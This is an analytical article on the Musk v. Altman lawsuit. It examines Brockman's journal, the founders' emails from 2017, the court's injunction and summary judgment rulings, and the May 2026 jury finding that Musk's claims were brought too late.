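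OpenAI says nobody lied to Musk, because nobody told him they had accepted his terms when they hadn't. It had likewise argued in its October 2025 court motion that there was no evidence the co-founders misled him in 2017. This is a good answer to the claim that they broke a promise, but it doesn't address the claim that they hid what they wanted, for which Musk relied on Brockman's journal.

### Brockman's journal

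Musk's lawyers obtained the journal in discovery, when each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The most embarrassing entry dates from September 2017, when Brockman was weighing Musk's terms. He wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting the terms would ruin "the economics" and their ability to choose.

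Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk that month, in "Honest Thoughts", that the prospect of a financial return had influenced them, so the journal adds a figure to a motive they had at least partly disclosed. At the trial Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

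The entry of 6 November 2017 matters more to the question of honesty. It begins with Altman, Sutskever and Brockman discussing whether to let Musk pursue AI inside Tesla. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy with a nonprofit. Altman said his views were weak and that they should work out the B-corp if the other two would not be happy with the nonprofit. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp."

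Musk's filing quoted that line as proof of a secret plan. OpenAI replied with more of the entry, in which Brockman ranked a B-corp with suitable control first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do their own thing third. He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. So they preferred the B-corp but had not yet decided to pursue it.

Brockman then considered what to tell Musk. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." The full passage reads more like a decision not to make a false promise than like worry about concealment, which is how Musk's side presented it. In the next lines, which the filing omitted, he drafted what they would say instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. He wrote that they needed at most $150 million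 for 2018 and that more money would not make them move faster at that point.

A later passage is harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman wrote that he could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit without "a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting the for-profit, "just without him". Musk's filing left out those last three words. They hurt Brockman by making Musk's exclusion explicit, but they also imply that the exclusion was what would be hidden from Musk, since he had wanted a for-profit himself.

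The meeting with Musk that followed went better than Brockman had feared. Musk complained that he was providing 70 percent of the cash and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" on hearing that OpenAI needed $10 billion, but he supported their trying. According to Brockman's notes, they told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise funds within the nonprofit. This was true, but they didn't tell him that they would have preferred a B-corp, or that "the true answer is that we want him out", as Brockman had written earlier in the entry. OpenAI says the preference for a B-corp was no secret from Musk and his staff. Zilis did discuss a B-corp with Brockman and Sutskever in October, but that plan included Musk.

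After the meeting Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting it to a B-corp without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The wording helps Musk, who accuses the founders of stealing a charity. But Brockman was describing a wrong to Musk, and he was deciding against it. Later events also don't fully match what he described, because Musk had left the board before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm.

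The resolution may not have lasted long. Days later, Brockman wrote under the heading "our plan" that "it would be nice to be making ..." and that they had been thinking they should perhaps "flip to a for profit". The order quotes these lines and the September line about $1 billion. OpenAI's January post, which accuses Musk of cherry-picking, includes none of them.

Together, the entries show that Brockman and Sutskever gave Musk an incomplete account of what they wanted. They are weaker evidence that the two had a settled plan to deceive him, because the founders kept trying to fund the nonprofit that winter. OpenAI also quotes Brockman's note that Sutskever felt they "morally should not be kicking elon out".

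### Money, computers and Musk's exit

Sutskever gave the jury a simpler reason for wanting a for-profit. He said that progress in AI needs a big computer, and that the question of how to get one was "the genesis of the for-profit conversations", according to The Ringer. This matches the emails from mid-2017, but not everything in Brockman's journal.

Sutskever also testified that when Musk left in early 2018, Musk told him OpenAI's chance of success was zero, not 1 percent. This supports OpenAI's claim about why Musk left. OpenAI's March 2024 post had supported that claim only with an email Musk wrote ten months after leaving. But the wording in the testimony is so close to that email that Sutskever could have been remembering the email rather than the conversation.

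Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in September 2017 and is now its "chief futurist", recalled Musk giving staff two reasons for leaving, neither of which was a defence of the nonprofit. He said Musk told them that Tesla was about to expand its AI work and would compete for the same engineers, and that he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. When Achiam objected that racing to build AGI was unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass", Local News Matters reported. Achiam holds OpenAI equity worth more than $10 million, so he isn't a neutral witness.

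Musk's best outside support comes from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who had no stake in Musk's quarrel with the founders but saw the same problem that Musk later took to court. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and services. Scott wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

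### The former employees

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in the case through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that giving up control would betray it. This argument doesn't depend on what Musk wanted in 2017. Even if he was a hypocrite, the charity still had a duty to the public, and employees who had joined because of its structure still had reason to object.

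Their concern had a basis in plans that, according to the order, Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022. One aim of the plans was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control" of the business. In May 2025, a month after the former employees' brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

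## How were the documents used in court, and what was decided?

Musk's emails and Brockman's journal were enough to get the case to a jury. But OpenAI had emails from 2018 and 2019 in which Altman told Musk about the for-profit arm. In May 2026, the jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge adopted their finding and dismissed the claims. No court has decided whether OpenAI made any promises or broke them.

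### From state court to federal court

The state suit ended before any judge could rule on the emails OpenAI had published in March 2024. Musk withdrew it on 11 June 2024. As OpenAI pointed out in its October 2025 motion, a hearing was due the next day on the defendants' demurrer, a request to throw out a complaint because it would fail even if everything in it were true.

Musk filed a federal suit, *Musk v. Altman* (case 4:24-cv-04722), on 5 August 2024. By November it had 26 claims, including fraud, racketeering and breaches of antitrust law. Zilis and xAI had joined as plaintiffs, and Microsoft had become a defendant. The founders' emails mattered most to the claim for breach of charitable trust, which means using money for something other than the charitable purpose it was given for.

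Musk's state complaint centred on a "Founding Agreement". The court dismissed his claim that this was an express contract. In October 2025 the judge made him choose between claiming an implied contract and claiming unjust enrichment, which means that someone has unfairly kept a benefit. He chose unjust enrichment, so he no longer had a separate contract claim.

### The injunction ruling of March 2025

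In late 2024 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. He generally had to show that he would probably win, that he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favored him. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025, but her reasoning was much more favorable to Musk than the result.

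The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) reviews seven email exchanges from 2015 to 2017 that Musk had submitted to show that his gifts depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. The most useful to him is from June 2015, when Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Others hardly touch on the question, such as one from February 2016 in which Musk urged Altman to hire the best people because DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." No separate contract or gift document set out any conditions.

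The judge read two of the 2017 emails generously to Musk. She described Zilis's August notes as a proposal by Altman and Brockman for OpenAI's structure, but Zilis was reporting a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever, who wanted limits on Musk's control. She read Musk's September "I've had enough" email as annoyance at a move towards profit. Musk did complain in it about paying for a start-up, but he was replying to an objection to his power over a for-profit that he had also been planning.

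The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence the founders had sought donations on these terms. She weighed this against evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She concluded that his chance of winning was a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

She thought, however, that if there was a trust, fairness and the public interest would favour Musk, and using tax-deductible gifts to fund a conversion would do irreparable harm. But she noted that Musk had weakened his argument about harm in February 2025, when he and a group of buyers offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. She offered to hold an expedited trial on the charitable trust claim that autumn.

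Ten days after the ruling, OpenAI (2025) gave a one-sided account of it. It quoted the judge as finding that Musk had not "demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits". In the full sentence, she wrote only that he had not shown enough for an injunction, because the existence of a trust was a toss-up. OpenAI omitted that reason, the reference to an injunction, and the offer of an early trial. It correctly said that she had dismissed several claims, but those concerned overlapping board members and self-dealing. She rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had no right to sue over the charitable trust.

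In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), the Stanford legal scholar Grundfest more accurately took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence before taking the drastic step of granting an injunction.

### Why the case went to a jury

In October 2025, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. At the hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said a jury had to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). She denied the request in writing on 15 January.

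OpenAI argued, among other things, that in legal terms Musk had not given it any cash. He had paid the money to Y Combinator's nonprofit arm and to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts run by firms such as Vanguard and Fidelity. The donor can recommend where the money goes, but the fund owns it. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge answered that Musk had recommended OpenAI and the funds had paid it as he advised. She reasoned that if donors lost the right to sue by using an intermediary, a great many charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce.

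OpenAI had a stronger argument about the terms of the gifts. A donation for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, and OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted donations. Musk testified that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. The judge left this dispute to the jury. The accounts are good evidence that OpenAI did not treat his money as restricted, but they do not rule out an understanding between the founders that the accountants were never told about.

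On the fraud claim, OpenAI argued that Altman's "enthusiastic" email and Zilis's reports of what the others wanted were "expressions of present feeling", not promises. The emails alone are naturally read that way. But Gonzalez Rogers read them alongside Brockman's journal, which made a difference at this stage because she thought it could suggest that Brockman meant to deceive Musk.

She also let Musk pursue his claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped the others breach their duties. She relied on Kevin Scott's 2018 message about the donors and on notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

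At summary judgment, the judge had to take the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, the party opposing the motion, so her ruling did not mean that she expected him to win. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted OpenAI as saying that the lawsuit "continues to be baseless", and the company could still try to prove that at trial.

### What Musk knew, and when

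At the trial, which ran from 27 April to 18 May 2026, the same documents were relevant to both whether OpenAI had made and broken promises and when Musk should have realised it. This put Musk in a difficult position, because the earlier he suspected his co-founders, the earlier the time limit for suing began.

Before the trial, Musk testified that he had started to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". OpenAI used this testimony to argue both that he had never relied on the others' reassurances and that he should have sued by 2020. Musk replied that they had then reassured him, and that he agreed to continue funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was". OpenAI also maintained that it had done nothing wrong. That may seem inconsistent with arguing that Musk should have noticed the wrongdoing years earlier, but defendants are allowed to make a second argument in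 case the first fails.

The deadline was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Some reports mention only the three-year limit. The judge had set the two-year limit in January, after Musk's lawyers conceded that the unjust enrichment claim was based on something like a contract, not fraud. The limits were counted back from August 2024, so Musk needed to show that he neither knew nor should have known of the breach before August 2021, or of the unjust enrichment before August 2022.

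OpenAI's evidence began well before either date, with a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, a summary of the proposed terms for investors, that Altman sent Musk on 31 August 2018. Musk did not respond, and Reuters reported that he testified he had not read the "fine print". This is a weak excuse in law because, as OpenAI pointed out in its motion, the time limit for a fraud claim starts to run once the claimant has facts that should make a reasonable person suspicious enough to investigate, even without actual knowledge of the fraud.

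On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of OpenAI LP. OpenAI published the announcement on 11 March, and that day Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest" in the for-profit arm. OpenAI's lawyers presented this request as his response to the draft. According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Musk never answered the draft and wrote only after seeing press coverage. The difference hardly matters for the deadline to sue, because either way he knew by 11 March that OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

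Musk's best answer was that he could know about a for-profit arm without knowing it had taken over. He said OpenAI had changed gradually and that its public statements were "bare bones". Altman had told him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had given him the details of the profit cap or told him that OpenAI had moved all its staff and almost all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Not telling him about the transfer was the more serious omission, because OpenAI had made the cap for its first investors public in March 2019.

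Musk told the jury that he understood what had happened only in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. According to FindLaw, he reasoned that Microsoft would not invest that much without expecting a large return, and concluded that OpenAI was a for-profit business worth $20 billion. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyers also argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, because Microsoft's investment that year removed the profit caps. But the January order shows that this investment still had a cap, though a very high one.

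Musk's own public comments from September 2020 are the hardest evidence for him to explain. After reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 model, he wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". These comments are close to the complaint he filed in 2024, and he made them eleven months before the earlier cut-off date. The notes of Microsoft's October 2020 meeting helped Musk argue that Microsoft knew of his objections, but they also suggest that he already had those objections by then.

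Zilis's position did not help Musk either. According to the plaintiffs' own complaint, she was a member of the nonprofit from March 2019 to March 2023, almost the whole period in dispute. Her knowledge does not prove that Musk knew the same things, but she had been his main source of information about OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

Brockman's journal could not help Musk much on this question. Musk could not have read it before discovery, so it helps explain why he did not know what Brockman privately wanted, but not how he could have missed a company that OpenAI had announced publicly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the defence also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the cut-off. His last payment, for rent, was on 14 September 2020.

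### The verdict

According to The Republic, the judge indicated in January that she would probably ask the jury to decide first when the alleged fraud took place. By the end of the trial, the verdict form had no fraud claim, but the question of timing still came first. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* describes a form with three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's alleged role in aiding the breach.

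On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that the charitable trust claim (Question 1) and the unjust enrichment claim (Question 3) had been brought too late. The instructions on the verdict form were then to skip the remaining questions. Daily Journal reported that the jurors also found the claim against Microsoft to be too late, but on Chakraborty's account they never reached the questions about Microsoft. That claim failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

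The jury was advisory, so its answers did not bind the judge. Gonzalez Rogers accepted them as the court's own finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and dismissed the claims as untimely. Ruwitch quoted her saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion. Her acceptance was more than a formality, since she had twice refused to decide the question herself and had now heard all the testimony.

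The verdict arrived while the judge was hearing evidence about remedies without the jury. Musk had asked for money for the charity and for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour. Wazzan attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the $38 million Musk gave. The judge never had to decide whether this estimate was reasonable.

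No one decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. The jurors also did not rule on two of OpenAI's defences, laches (the claim that Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants) and unclean hands (the claim that he had behaved too badly in the same matter to deserve a remedy).

The lawyers disagreed about how much the verdict meant. Steven Molo, for Musk, called the deadline a "technical" defence and said the evidence of a breach was strong. William Savitt, for OpenAI, called the decision "substantive" and said Musk had been saving up his claims to use against a competitor. Savitt is right that deadlines have a purpose. Much of this trial depended on memories of conversations nearly nine years earlier, and memories get less reliable with time. But he went too far when he told Daily Journal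 that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The jurors must have rejected Musk's account of when he should have known, but the questions they answered did not cover his motives or what his co-founders had promised him.

### The appeal

Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date by which someone should have known something is mostly a question of fact. Musk would probably do better to look for a legal error, such as a wrong jury instruction about when the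 time limit for suing starts. Even if he won the appeal, he would have to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI breached it.

The verdict also did not cover part of the original lawsuit. In 2025 the judge had postponed the antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk to a second phase. These were still pending in January 2026.

OpenAI writes, on an undated page about its disputes with Musk, that the court has "affirmed" the verdict. Lawyers normally use that word when a higher court upholds a lower court's decision, so readers could easily think Musk has already lost his appeal. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. OpenAI does not explain the word, but the description fits Gonzalez Rogers's decision on 18 May to adopt the verdict. OpenAI also writes that the jurors reached their verdict after "carefully weighing all the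 evidence over a number of weeks". They heard evidence for three weeks, but most of it concerned questions they never had to answer.
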